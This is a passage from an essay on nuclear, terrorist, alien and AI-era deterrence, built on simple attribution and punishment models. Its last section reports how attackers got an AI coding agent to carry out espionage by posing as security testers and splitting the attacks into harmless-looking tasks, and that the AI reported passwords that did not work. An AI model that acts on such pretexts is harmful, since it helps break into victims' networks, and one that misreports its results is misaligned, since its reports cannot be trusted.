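Here *q* is the chance that a first strike disarms the victim, and *a* is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker. For Hobbes's sleeping man, *q* is close to 1. The superpowers spent heavily to make *q* small, and *a* was close to 1 without much effort.

With the values used before, death is a loss of 100 to either side, an unpunished strike is a gain of 5, and *q* is 0.01. If the victim always identifies the attacker, *r* is 0.99 and the strike threshold *p\** is about 99%, so the attacker does better to wait unless he is almost certain that the other side will attack. If the victim identifies the attacker only one time in ten, *r* falls to 0.099 and the threshold falls to (0.099 × 100 − 0.901 × 5) / 100, or about 5.4%. The victim's weapons are as safe as before, but the attacker is now nearly as ready to strike as a man who finds his enemy asleep. If the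 chance of identification, *a*, falls below about 4.8%, the threshold is below zero, and he would attack someone he knew to be harmless.

Better submarines would do almost nothing about this, because with *a* at 0.1, even making the victim's weapons perfectly safe would raise the threshold only from 5.4% to 5.5%.

The formula treats the two chances as unrelated, although an attack that destroys a victim's headquarters might also destroy the evidence. It also ignores the possibility that the victim punishes an innocent player. Players have less reason to hold back if the victim may blame them anyway.

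Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* describes a case involving states and their suspected agents. In the early 2000s, in a breach later called Titan Rain, hackers entered a series of secure American military networks and took helicopter specifications, the Air Force's flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter. The United States had the means to retaliate against almost anyone but did not, which the article attributes to the difficulty of identifying the attackers.

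### How one suspect gives cover to another

Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, quote William Lynn, then the American deputy defence secretary, who said in 2010 that "a missile comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. It was already well known that a penalty deters less when it may not reach the guilty party. They ask what else changes when there are several suspects and each knows that the victim is unsure who attacked.

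Their game has one defender and a fixed number of possible attackers. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack, and only he knows how much he would gain from it. The defender then receives a signal, which is all the evidence she has, such as which systems the attack hit, which servers it came from and the style of the code. She wants to punish the guilty party but is worse off if she punishes an innocent one, so she retaliates only when she is confident enough of a suspect's guilt.

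The evidence can mislead her in several ways, and Baliga and colleagues have a real case for each:

- **Misidentification.** In 1998 the US Defense Department found intruders in its networks, apparently working from Abu Dhabi, while it was preparing for possible action against Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.
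- **Detection failure.** The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear plant at Natanz for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, bad engineering or sabotage by their own people.
- **False alarm.** In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers as a test.

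The main result is that when one suspect becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before, and usually more. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a certain kind of evidence turns up four times as often when country B attacks as when country A does, and the defender retaliates only if she is at least 75% sure who attacked. If A and B are equally likely to attack, the evidence makes her 80% sure that it was B, and she retaliates. If A becomes twice as likely to attack as B, the same evidence makes her only 67% sure, and she does not retaliate. A's aggression has made it safer for B to attack, even though B is no better at hiding.

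This does not spiral without limit, because the defender's suspicion depends on how often each suspect attacks relative to the others. If every suspect attacked twice as often, each would look at least as guilty as before and would face at least as much retaliation. Baliga and colleagues prove that their game always settles at a single outcome, whereas models of crime waves, in which criminals overstretch the police, often have several possible outcomes.

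States seem to understand that they can shift blame for an attack by imitating a state already known for attacking others. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. North Korea was already a natural suspect because it had hacked Sony Pictures. Baliga and colleagues find that in a version of their game where attackers can imitate each other, the most aggressive attackers are the most likely to be imitated.

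Better evidence usually helps the defender, but it can weaken deterrence. In one of their examples, Iran faces Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, but every attack that looks Saudi is Saudi. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Then Iran learns to detect every Israeli attack, but those it used to miss now look Saudi. Iran is no longer sure enough about attacks that look Saudi, so it stops punishing them, and Saudi Arabia attacks whenever it can. Some Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran becomes less sure about attacks that look Israeli and stops punishing those too. Both countries end up attacking at every opportunity, even though Iran now misses fewer attacks.

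Baliga and colleagues conclude that the United States cannot safely follow its 2018 defence strategy's proposal to concentrate on China and Russia. If it ignores weaker opponents, they will attack more, which makes China and Russia less suspect when an attack occurs and gives them new opportunities to attack. This is a theoretical result, and the Olympic attack illustrates it but does not show how large the effect is.

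The defender in this game would always be willing to retaliate if she knew who was guilty, and she knows the complete list of possible attackers. These assumptions fairly describe a government facing a handful of hostile states, but they fit a world of individuals much less well, because the same evidence identifies the culprit less reliably when there are more suspects. Suppose that a clue always fits the guilty party and has a 1% chance of fitting each innocent one. With nine equally likely suspects, a suspect whom the clue fits is guilty with a probability of about 93%. With a million, the clue also fits about ten thousand innocent people, and the probability falls to about one in ten thousand. To be as sure as before, a victim would need evidence more than a hundred thousand times as precise.

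### How often investigators trace terrorists

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press doubted that retaliatory forces are as safe as Waltz and Jervis thought, but they are much more confident that the source of an attack can be identified. In *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (2013), they studied the fear that a hostile state might give terrorists a nuclear weapon and escape retaliation by staying anonymous. This fear was one of the main arguments for invading Iraq in 2003. Because no nuclear terrorist attack has ever happened, they used a decade of data on ordinary terrorism.

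Investigators identified the attackers more often when more people died. The figures come from the Global Terrorism Database, whose researchers could name the attacker in only 40 to 45% of all attacks, according to Leah's review. For attacks that killed at least 100 people, the proportion was 73%. *The Sham of All Fears* (2013) reports that the attacker was identified in 36 of the 37 attacks (97%) that killed at least ten people on the territory of the United States or a major ally.

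The table puts these rates into the simple model as values of *a*, with the other numbers unchanged.

| Chance of identifying the attacker | Source of the figure | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Roughly the Cold War | 99% |
| 97% | Ten or more dead, on US or major allied territory | 96% |
| 73% | 100 or more dead | 71% |
| 40% | All terrorist attacks, lower estimate | 37% |
| 10% | Invented | 5% |

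These thresholds apply to an attacker who fears retaliation as much as death, knows his chance of getting caught, and can be punished once identified. Many terrorists could not be punished. Investigators traced nearly all the large attacks on the United States and its allies, but the attackers had gone ahead anyway. The identification rates therefore matter most for deterring a government that might sponsor terrorists, because it has a country to lose.

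Lieber and Press argue that a government that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not hide, because it would have to choose a group it had trusted for years, and most groups have only one or two sponsors. Of the few countries that sponsor terrorism, they considered only Pakistan to have nuclear weapons or enough material to make one. A reader of their article asked whether a government might admit that the bomb was its own but blame a rogue commander. Press replied that if an adviser proposed this to Iran's supreme leader, relying on American and Israeli mercy, the adviser would be hanged.

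Lieber and Press relied little on nuclear forensics, which matches the remains of a bomb to the reactor or enrichment plant that produced its material. Their *International Security* policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, credits past successes in attribution to phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies. Press added that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

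This is good evidence that large attacks rarely stay anonymous, since the worse the attack, the harder governments look for the culprit. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who has planned above all to stay hidden, because some of the terrorist groups in the data presumably wanted credit. Leah found the argument convincing but noted that it assumes the material came from a state and not from an individual such as A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology abroad. Tracing is easy because the list of possible sponsors is short, and an attacker who needs no sponsor is not on it. For cyberattacks, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI may obscure many of the markers police now use to trace the source, which would lead more people to risk an attack.

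### Can unseen strangers restrain an attacker?

There is a reasonable argument that a first strike is less attractive when there are many unknown parties. It comes mainly from writing about whether humanity should reveal itself to extraterrestrial civilisations. *The Dark Forest* (2008), a novel by the Chinese writer Liu Cixin, made the case against doing so famous. In the novel, the universe is like a forest full of silent hunters, and any civilisation that finds another should destroy it at once.

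In *A Game of Stars*, Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018) used game theory to raise a similar worry. They modelled first contact as a two-player game like the Cold War, in which mutual distrust could lead both civilisations into what they call a Hobbesian trap. Peace is possible in the game, but war is *risk-dominant*, meaning that attacking is the better choice for a player who thinks the other is as likely to attack as not. War is also risk-dominant in Moehler's assurance game, where the threshold for attacking was a one-third chance that the other player would attack.

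Jebari and Asker (2024) later argued in *Saved by the Dark Forest* that we should not assume there are only two players. If we found one civilisation nearby, we should suspect that there are many others we have not seen, because having a neighbour would be a remarkable coincidence if civilisations were very rare. With so many others out there, there may be some mechanism that stops them from attacking us. If we and our neighbour both reasoned like this, each would think an attack by the other unlikely, and neither would have a reason to strike first.

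They leave the mechanism open. One candidate is fear of witnesses. *MAD with Aliens?* (Korhonen, 2013) extends the lessons of the Cold War to civilisations far apart in space and concludes that even irrationally aggressive ones can probably be deterred, partly because an attacker has to allow for witnesses it has not detected. This is close to Kavka's objection that attacking first makes a man everybody's enemy.

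Small chances add up across witnesses as they do across the million attackers. Suppose that each witness has an independent 1% chance of seeing who struck and punishing him. With one hundred witnesses, the attacker has about a 63% chance of being punished, and with five hundred, over 99%, even if the victim is dead. So a crowd can make an attack more likely but also riskier for the attacker. Which effect is larger depends on how many of the strangers would punish an attack and how many would commit one.

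A civilisation's survival so far is weak evidence that anything is holding others back from destroying it. Any civilisation that can examine its own history has not yet been destroyed, and this would be true in a peaceful universe or a very dangerous one.

### A known aggressor and unknown bystanders

*First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a preprint by a computer scientist at the University of Utah, examines more precisely how unseen parties affect the case for striking first. Dam calls a roster *open* when no party can know that its list of the others is complete. Dam found that ten of sixteen earlier treatments of the question assumed a known set of players. Baliga and colleagues also assume one, since their defender never doubts who the suspects are.

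One of Dam's examples gives a party about the strongest possible justification for striking first. The party wants to live as long as possible, and has a 90% chance of surviving each time step even if nobody attacks. It has located an aggressor that will certainly attack it in every step after the first, with a 99% chance of killing it each time. Each of the party's own strikes has a 90% chance of destroying the aggressor. Over three steps, the party can expect to be alive at the start of 2.63 of them if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking is better by 0.722 of a step as long as nobody else is involved.

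Now suppose that there may be a hidden bystander. In the case least favourable to striking, the bystander destroys the aggressor during the first step whether or not the party strikes. It then protects the party if the party held back, and attacks it if the party struck. Holding back is then better by almost 0.9 of a step. If this case has probability *w*, and otherwise no bystander acts, striking gains about 0.722 × (1 − *w*) − 0.9 × *w* steps on average, which is positive only while *w* is below 0.445.

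Striking is the better choice below 0.445, whatever the party believes the bystander would do. Above that figure, the better choice depends on those beliefs. For example, someone who expects the bystander to attack him regardless may still do better to strike.

The threshold falls as the party looks further ahead, to 0.398 over six later steps and 0.039 over two hundred. Striking gains the party less than about eight steps of survival, however far ahead it looks, because even after destroying the aggressor it has a one in ten chance of dying in every quiet step. But a bystander powerful enough to keep the party safe could give it nearly two hundred steps, so over such a long period even a small chance of losing that help outweighs the gain from striking.

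This result depends heavily on what the bystander can do. If it can attack but never help, the threshold over two hundred steps is 0.474 instead of 0.039. The threshold also depends on distance, because a remote bystander's response cannot travel faster than light. Over six later steps, the threshold rises from 0.398 to 0.768 if no response can arrive before the fifth step.

This does not prove that strangers keep the peace. Dam recommends neither striking nor holding back, since an argument for holding back that considers only the located party has the same weakness as one for striking. In another example, striking helps. A strong hidden attacker with a 99% chance of success is about to attack the party. If the party strikes its neighbour, it reveals itself to a weak attacker with a 10% chance of success, which attacks first. The strong attacker, now less sure of finding the party alive,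 uses its only attack elsewhere. On average, the party is then alive at the start of 4.87 of seven steps, compared with 1.97 if it does nothing.

### Do the models of strangers apply to people?

Civilisations separated by light years would know much less about each other than people on Earth do. They cannot talk easily, and each must allow for undetected neighbours of unlimited power. On Earth, the parties best able to punish an attack are states, and everybody knows they exist. Most of the people an attacker does not know about are weak, and few would take risks to avenge a stranger.

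The strike in these models is also a way to remove a threat, and Dam's party wants only to survive. Such an attacker is more like Hobbes's moderate, who attacks his neighbour out of fear, than like a terrorist or a thief. A frightened moderate has good reason to hesitate if someone might be watching, because a witness, such as his neighbour's cousin, could take revenge. That possibility would not deter a man who expects to die in his own attack.

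That reason depends on the witness knowing who did it, as Nuer neighbours normally did. Among strangers who cannot tell who attacked, additional witnesses add little deterrence. If five hundred people each have a 1% chance of punishing an attacker they can identify, but there is only a 10% chance that anyone identifies him, his risk of punishment is just under 10%. Another five hundred witnesses would not raise it above 10%.

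## Why does deterrence need something to threaten and a clear line?

A government can survive a first strike, know who launched it, and still fail to deter if retaliation would harm nothing the attacker cares about. In the simple model, the attacker's loss from punishment is *D*, which has been 100 so far, the same as death. If we keep the superpowers' other numbers (*r* = 0.99, *G* = 5, *L* = 100) and cut *D* to 5, the strike threshold falls from about 99% to about 4.9%. If *D* is zero, the threshold is just below zero, and any gain at all makes striking worthwhile. Better submarines and better detective work cannot make up for this, since *r* is already almost as high as it can go.

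An attacker with *L* at 100 and *D* at 5 would suffer greatly from a surprise attack but very little from retaliation he had prepared for. A government that evacuated its cities before striking might be in that position.

### Cities as hostages

Nearly all of Hobbes's individuals feared death, so they had something to lose, but they had no way to prove to each other that they would not attack. A king could once reassure a rival by sending his son to live at the rival's court. The rival could then kill the boy, so he had reason to believe that the king would not attack. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described the nuclear balance as a huge modern version of this exchange of hostages. *The Big Fist*, Delmar's review of Schelling's next book, quotes other old customs that Schelling admired and that also required no trust between the two sides, such as drinking wine from the same glass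 to show that it held no poison.

The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky used the comparison with hostages in the title of a 1973 article, "The Mutual Hostage Relationship Between America and Russia". Shue's *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (1985) cites it as a reply to the strategist Fred Iklé, who had asked whether nuclear deterrence could last to the end of the century.

Many strategists thought this mutual exposure made peace more stable, and that reasoning led to the 1972 limits on missile defences. In the model, a country that could protect its people well enough to cut its *D* to 5 would do better to strike whenever it thought the chance of being attacked was above one in twenty. Similarly, Schelling found weapons that could only kill people less alarming than weapons that could destroy missiles, because bombing an enemy's cities does not disarm him. The conclusion is unpleasant, since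 each government's restraint then depends on leaving its own citizens unprotected.

States are well suited to deterrence because their territory cannot move, most of their people cannot leave, and their leaders usually want to keep ruling both.

### What if the leaders don't value their people?

A ruler who cares little about his subjects' lives may still value his own life, his army and his party's hold on power. Wohlstetter was not sure that huge losses would deter the Soviet leaders, and Mao Zedong sounded even less concerned about such losses. In 1957 Mao told a meeting of communist parties in Moscow that if half of mankind died in a nuclear war, the other half would remain and imperialism would be gone. But when the Chinese leaders feared a Soviet attack in October 1969, Mao and most of the others left Beijing.

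American planners therefore also targeted the Soviet leadership and its means of control. This is dangerous because in a crisis the leaders might conclude they would die anyway. An attack on them might also kill the only people who could order a ceasefire.

Nobody knew how large *D* was for a Soviet leader. Shue criticises strategists who claimed that the United States could deter a Soviet attack on its cities if it could do equal damage in return. They assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to do as much damage as they could and also weighed costs and benefits carefully. Shue objects that it might take a threat of twice the damage to deter leaders that violent, and that half might be enough to deter leaders that careful.

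The exact figure may not matter much because, as Kavka argues, nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that even a modest chance of it outweighs any plausible political gain. In the model, with *G* at 5, an unprovoked attack stops being worthwhile once the chance of punishment exceeds 4.8% if *D* is 100, 20% if *D* is 20, and 50% if *D* is 5. So a big enough hostage can make up for doubts about whether the victim would retaliate, at least when the attacker wants a gain and is not striking out of fear.

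### Is it wrong to threaten the innocent?

In a feud, a man may be killed for something his cousin did. Nuclear deterrence extends this group liability to whole nations, and many people thought it wrong even if it worked. The English philosopher Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), argues that nothing could justify carrying out the threat. Some defenders of deterrence hoped that a strike on armies, transport and command posts would be enough. Kenny replies by citing a British government exercise that assumed no bombs would fall on inner London. A study of its consequences still estimated 5 million deaths in the London area within two months. He expects that a similar attack on the Soviet Union and its allies would kill tens of millions.

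Kenny also finds it hard to deny that if an act is wrong, intending it is wrong too. On that view, a government that means its nuclear threat intends a massacre, and one that does not mean it is deceiving people, although Kenny warns that this argument is a little hasty. The American Catholic bishops and Cardinal Basil Hume in Britain took the middle position that a country may keep nuclear weapons for now as a deterrent but must never use them on civilians. Kenny thinks this is consistent up to a point, since firing the missiles after deterrence had failed could not make it succeed. But if a government announced that it would never fire them, he does not see why they would still deter anyone.

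Kavka agrees that retaliating would be wrong but argues that intending to retaliate can be right. He imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because spies would discover a bluff. Forming the intention will very probably save millions of lives, and the nation will very probably never have to act on it.

Kavka concludes that a rational and good person could not form this intention, because she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to carry it out. He also concludes that it might therefore be right for her to try to become a worse person, one who would carry it out.

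The philosopher James Sterba objected that a gunman who says "your money or your life" also hopes he will not have to shoot, and we still condemn him. Kavka replied that the gunman is not preventing any injustice. If you had stolen the money from him, and he needed it for an operation to save his child, his threat would no longer be obviously wrong.

Contrary to Sterba, David Gauthier held that if it is rational to form the intention, it must be rational to carry it out. Kavka answered with a story in which a rich eccentric will pay you a million dollars in the morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day. Once you have the money, you have no reason to drink it, although you had an excellent reason to intend to.

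Kavka also suggested that Soviet civilians were partly responsible for their government's actions, and so partly liable to be threatened. Shue rejects this completely, because very few people in a dictatorship have any say in its policies, and most of the civilians were women and children. Kavka's main argument does not depend on the civilians being partly responsible, since it assumes that the people under threat are innocent.

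If good leaders could not bring themselves to retaliate, an enemy might count on that. One answer is that having the weapons is enough, because no enemy could be sure that leaders would hold back. Kavka considers a policy in which leaders keep the missiles and plans but do not decide in advance whether to use them. He doubts that it is morally better, since the leaders might well retaliate, and he fears that it would deter a reckless opponent less reliably. British practice is a little like this. Each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government, and nobody else knows their contents.

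None of these arguments shows that the threat failed to keep the peace. But anyone who accepts Kenny's view has a reason not to copy the Cold War arrangement even if it worked.

### What terrorists have to lose

*Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2005) argues that three common objections to deterring terrorists are weaker than they look. The objections are that terrorists are irrational, are willing to die, and have no known location to retaliate against. But terrorist groups usually choose tactics that serve their goals, a large attack needs many people who do not plan to die in it, and the groups often operate from known areas.

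The simple model understates how hard it is to deter the bomber himself, because it assumes that punishment cancels the attacker's gain. A man who wants his victims dead keeps that gain even if he is punished. If he gains 5 from the attack and loses only 5 from punishment, his threshold is below zero even when *r* is 0.99.

The people behind him are easier to influence. Financiers have property that governments can seize, and states that shelter terrorists have a country to lose. Threats also work better early on, when success is uncertain. Mohammed Atta, who led the hijackers of 11 September 2001, began planning and recruiting in Hamburg five years before the attack. If a financier values a successful attack at 100 and the plan has a 5% chance of working when somebody first asks him for money, an expected punishment of 6 is enough to deter him. Once the chance has risen to 90%, the expected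 punishment must exceed 90.

Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening a group's political goals, because people who would die for a cause may still be afraid of harming it. In 2005 the American government listed 42 foreign terrorist organisations, most of which cared mainly about a local conflict in which the United States had little stake. The United States could threaten to intervene against any of these groups that helped al-Qaida and leave the others alone.

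Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front, which fought for Muslim self-rule in the southern Philippines. In the 1990s it let foreign militants train in its camps, including members of Jemaah Islamiah, which later bombed Bali. The Philippine army overran the Front's main base in 2000, but the Front kept fighting. After September 2001 the United States threatened to add it to the terrorist list, which would have restricted its fundraising abroad. The United States later threatened to withhold $30 million in aid from the Front's region. In November 2002 the Front promised to help arrest about a hundred suspected members of al-Qaida and Jemaah Islamiah, and by 2004 it was giving the army intelligence about kidnappers.

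In 2002, 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops attacked a smaller group, Abu Sayyaf. They killed several hundred of its members, but most of its leaders survived and the group moved to another island. Two of the three hostages the troops were trying to free died.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Threats, aid and peace talks came together, so we cannot tell which changed the Front's behaviour. The talks had begun years earlier, and much of the information comes from the Philippine government, which, as Trager and Zagorcheva admit, changed its account of the Front's foreign links to suit its political needs. In 2015 Philippine police killed a Malaysian bomb-maker in an area where the Front had fighters, and 44 police officers died in the fighting that followed. The Front may not have been sheltering him, but the incident is a reason not to treat its earlier promises as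 a complete break.

Another of their examples is a 1996 agreement between Israel and the Lebanese movement Hezbollah. After an Israeli bombardment drove 400,000 people from their homes in Lebanon, Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. Trager and Zagorcheva wrote that the agreement seemed to have limited the conflict ever since. A few months after they wrote this, in July 2006, Hezbollah raided across the border and captured two Israeli soldiers, and a month-long war began in which it fired thousands of rockets into Israel. Still, ten years of partial restraint suggests that Hezbollah could be influenced.

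Trager and Zagorcheva accept that no threat will deter a highly motivated group whose aims are exactly opposed to the deterring state's, and they put parts of al-Qaida in this class. Such a group may hold back only to prepare a bigger attack. They also decline to explore threats against terrorists' families, which they expect would often increase support for the terrorists. Fisher (2007), in *Deterrence, Terrorism, and American Values*, accepts that deterrence may be possible in theory but thinks the necessary policies would conflict with core American values. The moral objection to hostages applies here too, because the easiest people to find are often the least guilty.

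### Why the nuclear line was so clear

A hostage deters an opponent only if the opponent knows what would put it in danger. *The Art of Commitment*, the second chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), argues that the hardest part of deterrence is communicating one's own intentions. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody thought he had first checked whether fighting was worth it. People expect a country to defend its homeland, but many other places are not worth a war, so a threat to fight for them can sound like a bluff.

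Using a nuclear weapon crossed an unusually clear line. A small nuclear weapon need not do more damage than a heavy conventional bombardment, and Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that nuclear weapons were set apart largely by a shared tradition of treating them as different. The line was easy to recognise because a weapon is either nuclear or it isn't. A rule against all use also needs no negotiation, whereas a rule allowing only small weapons, or only use at sea, would lead to arguments about what counts.

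Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that this tradition became a moral prohibition, which held back American leaders even when they had little to fear. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Vietnam, although North Vietnam had none to retaliate with. The taboo is one possible explanation, but North Vietnam also had nuclear-armed allies, and the jungle offered few good targets. Survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki have worked to keep the prohibition alive. Zielinski (2025), in *Ending nuclear weapons, before they end us*, notes that their organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, won the Nobel Peace Prize for its testimony that nuclear weapons must never be used again.

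Even a clear line does not prevent everything it is meant to prevent. Shue pointed out in 1985 that precise conventional weapons might one day destroy Soviet nuclear missiles without breaking the taboo on using nuclear weapons. There was also no equally clear line beyond the first use. Shue quotes the strategist Desmond Ball, who judged that Soviet doctrine called for massive strikes as soon as anyone crossed the nuclear threshold, so an American president could not count on keeping a nuclear exchange limited.

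### How small steps wear a line away

Vaguer lines are easier to erode. Athenarium, a blog that summarises *Arms and Influence*, repeats Schelling's example of a child told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. No single movement seems worth punishing, and soon his parents are shouting at him not to swim out of sight.

Strategists call these *salami tactics*. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) traces the phrase to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted that he had got his rivals to cut off parts of their own party like slices of salami. According to Maass, the method appeals to an expanding state when retaliation would hurt it badly and its opponent is unlikely to reverse the gains.

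The standard worry was West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. *Credible Commitments*, lecture notes by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev, describes how the city might fall without an obvious invasion. After some border clashes, the Soviets send a division to keep things calm. They close the road to the city, citing sovereignty, and then the East Germans offer to help by supplying it.

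An attacker who takes a city in small steps can run much less risk than one who seizes it at once. If seizing it at once has a 90% chance of provoking retaliation, and each of ten small steps has an independent 2% chance, the chance that any of the ten provokes retaliation is only about 18%. If retaliating would do the defender 3 units of harm and each step takes 1 unit from him, he is right each time that the step is not worth fighting over, but he loses 10 in total. He can avoid this only by treating each step as part of an attempt to take the whole city.

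The Western powers kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, too few to stop the Soviet army. Schelling explained that their purpose was to die if it attacked, because no American government could then have failed to respond. Their presence turned a vague promise into a line that the Soviets could not cross without noticing. It did not prevent smaller changes, such as East Germany's construction of the Berlin Wall in 1961. It was unclear whether the Western commitment covered the wall, and the Soviets had probably expected the West to decide that it did not.

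### The full formula

The chance of punishment therefore depends on one more thing. If *c* is the chance that the victim treats the act as calling for retaliation, then

*r* = (1 − *q*) × *a* × *c*

where *q* is still the chance that a first strike disarms the victim and *a* the chance that the victim identifies the attacker. A victim may hold back because it is not sure that anyone crossed the line, or because it decides that the crossing is not worth a war, and *c* covers both. The table keeps *q* at 0.01, *a* at 1, *G* at 5, and *D* and *L* at 100.

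| Attacker's estimate of *c* | Chance of punishment (*r*) | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.495 | 47% |
| 0.1 | 0.099 | 5% |
| 0.04 | 0.040 | below zero |

Because the formula multiplies the three chances, several small weaknesses can lower *r* as much as one large one. If the victim has an 80% chance of keeping its weapons, an 80% chance of naming the attacker and an 80% chance of deciding to respond, *r* is about 0.51 and the threshold is about 49%. In practice the chances are not independent, since a victim that doubts who attacked it may also doubt that the event was an attack.

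Trager and Zagorcheva cite a count that suggests a very low *c* for terrorism. Between 1983 and 1998 there were about 2,400 terrorist incidents against American targets, and the United States retaliated with military force three times. Many of the incidents were presumably minor, and police and courts dealt with some of them, so the real chance of punishment was higher than one in 800. But Osama bin Laden may have concluded from the American withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia that the United States would not accept the losses that a serious response would bring.

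### Korea, 1950

In a speech in January 1950, the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described a defensive perimeter in the Pacific that ran from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Philippines. South Korea, which American combat troops had left the previous summer, was outside it. Acheson said that people beyond the perimeter would have to rely first on their own resistance and then on the commitments of the United Nations, but it was unclear how much those commitments meant. North Korea invaded on 25 June with Soviet weapons and Stalin's approval, and within a week President Truman ordered American ground troops to fight.

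The other three conditions held fairly well. There were few players, and everyone knew who had invaded. An attack on South Korea could not disarm the United States, and both North Korea and the Soviet Union had a great deal to lose. But Stalin seems to have thought the Americans were unlikely to go to war over the invasion. Soviet documents released in the 1990s show that in 1949 he turned down North Korean requests to invade, and that he agreed early the next year. Historians disagree about how much Acheson's speech mattered, because the communist victory in China and the first Soviet atomic test had also made Stalin more confident.

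A clearer warning might have prevented the war, but the American government was in no position to give one. Its military planners had judged South Korea to be of little strategic value, and Truman did not decide it was worth fighting for until after the invasion. Schelling observed that nations sometimes make threats sincerely and then change their minds when the time comes. In Korea the United States changed its mind in the other direction, going to war after making no threat. The war killed more than 30,000 Americans and well over a million Koreans.

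## Do states that attack with AI, or race to build it, meet the conditions?

Strategists developed deterrence theory for states, so a state armed with AI is the attacker most likely to fit it. Such a state has much to lose, and its rivals usually have forces of their own. How well the four conditions hold depends on what the state does with AI. It might break into another country's computers, race to build an AI that no rival could resist, or search for the hidden missiles that nuclear retaliation depends on.

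### Cyber attacks

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic found that somebody was using Claude Code, its AI system for programmers, to break into other organisations' networks. Claude Code is an *AI agent*, a system that uses tools to carry out long tasks with little human direction. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among roughly 30 targets. The attackers got into a handful of them.

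The attackers told the AI that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that looked harmless on their own, such as checking a password or sorting through a stolen database. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. In one sequence, it spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. The AI also reported finding passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its output.

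Anthropic blamed the attack on a group sponsored by the Chinese state, which it labelled GTG-1002. According to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), the company had "high confidence" in this but did not explain how it had identified the hackers or name their targets. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence". Anthropic closed the accounts over ten days, warned victims and informed the authorities. It reported no punishment. Closing accounts is deterrence by denial, since it makes the next attack harder but does little to punish the people who ordered this one.

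AI may make such attacks harder to trace. Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that an operator who does less of the work leaves fewer clues. If Russian and Chinese hackers use the same AI to write an attack script, the script won't help investigators tell them apart. An attacker could also tell the AI to imitate another country's hackers.

An attacker's skill used to help investigators work out who was behind an attack, but it is becoming a weaker clue. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop summarises it as evidence that AI has removed the advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. The cases include a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates producing hacking tools.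 Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that people mostly supervised the AI in many of the attacks.

The clue in the earlier example wrongly fits 1% of innocent suspects. If only five governments had the skill for an attack and all were equally likely to try it, a government that fit the clue would have a 96% chance of being guilty. If two hundred criminal groups acquired the same skill and were just as likely to attack, that chance would fall to 33%.

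Much of the other evidence would survive. Lohn mentions motives, ownership of the machines used in the attack, and what leaders say to their subordinates. AI could also help investigators sort this evidence in days instead of months, while the public is still angry enough to support a response. Attackers who use a company's AI over the internet leave records on its servers, which let Anthropic reconstruct the GTG-1002 campaign, but attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own machines leave no such records.

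Identifying an attacker does little to deter it if nobody responds. Lohn writes that cyber attacks have a reputation as a "penalty-free form of aggression", because governments have learned to keep them below the level that would provoke a war. Suppose stolen secrets are worth 5 to a government, which keeps them whether or not anyone punishes it. If victims identify it 90% of the time, but respond in only 5% of those cases, with sanctions that cause it a loss of 10, its expected loss is 0.45. That is far less than the 5 it gains, so it has reason to go on stealing.

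The same government would expect to lose by cutting off a rival's electricity in winter. If the victim again identifies it 90% of the time, responds in 90% of those cases and does 100 in damage, the expected loss is 81. Even if AI reduced the chance of identification to 20%, the expected loss would still be 18, far more than a gain of 5. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that states will keep spying with AI and will usually stop short of mass destruction, as they did before they had it.

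The victim of a cyber attack normally keeps its means of retaliation, since a hacker who blacks out a city has not destroyed the army. Threatening a cyber attack in return is hard because, as Lohn notes, describing a cyber weapon in detail lets the opponent fix the weakness it relies on. The victim can still threaten sanctions or bombs.

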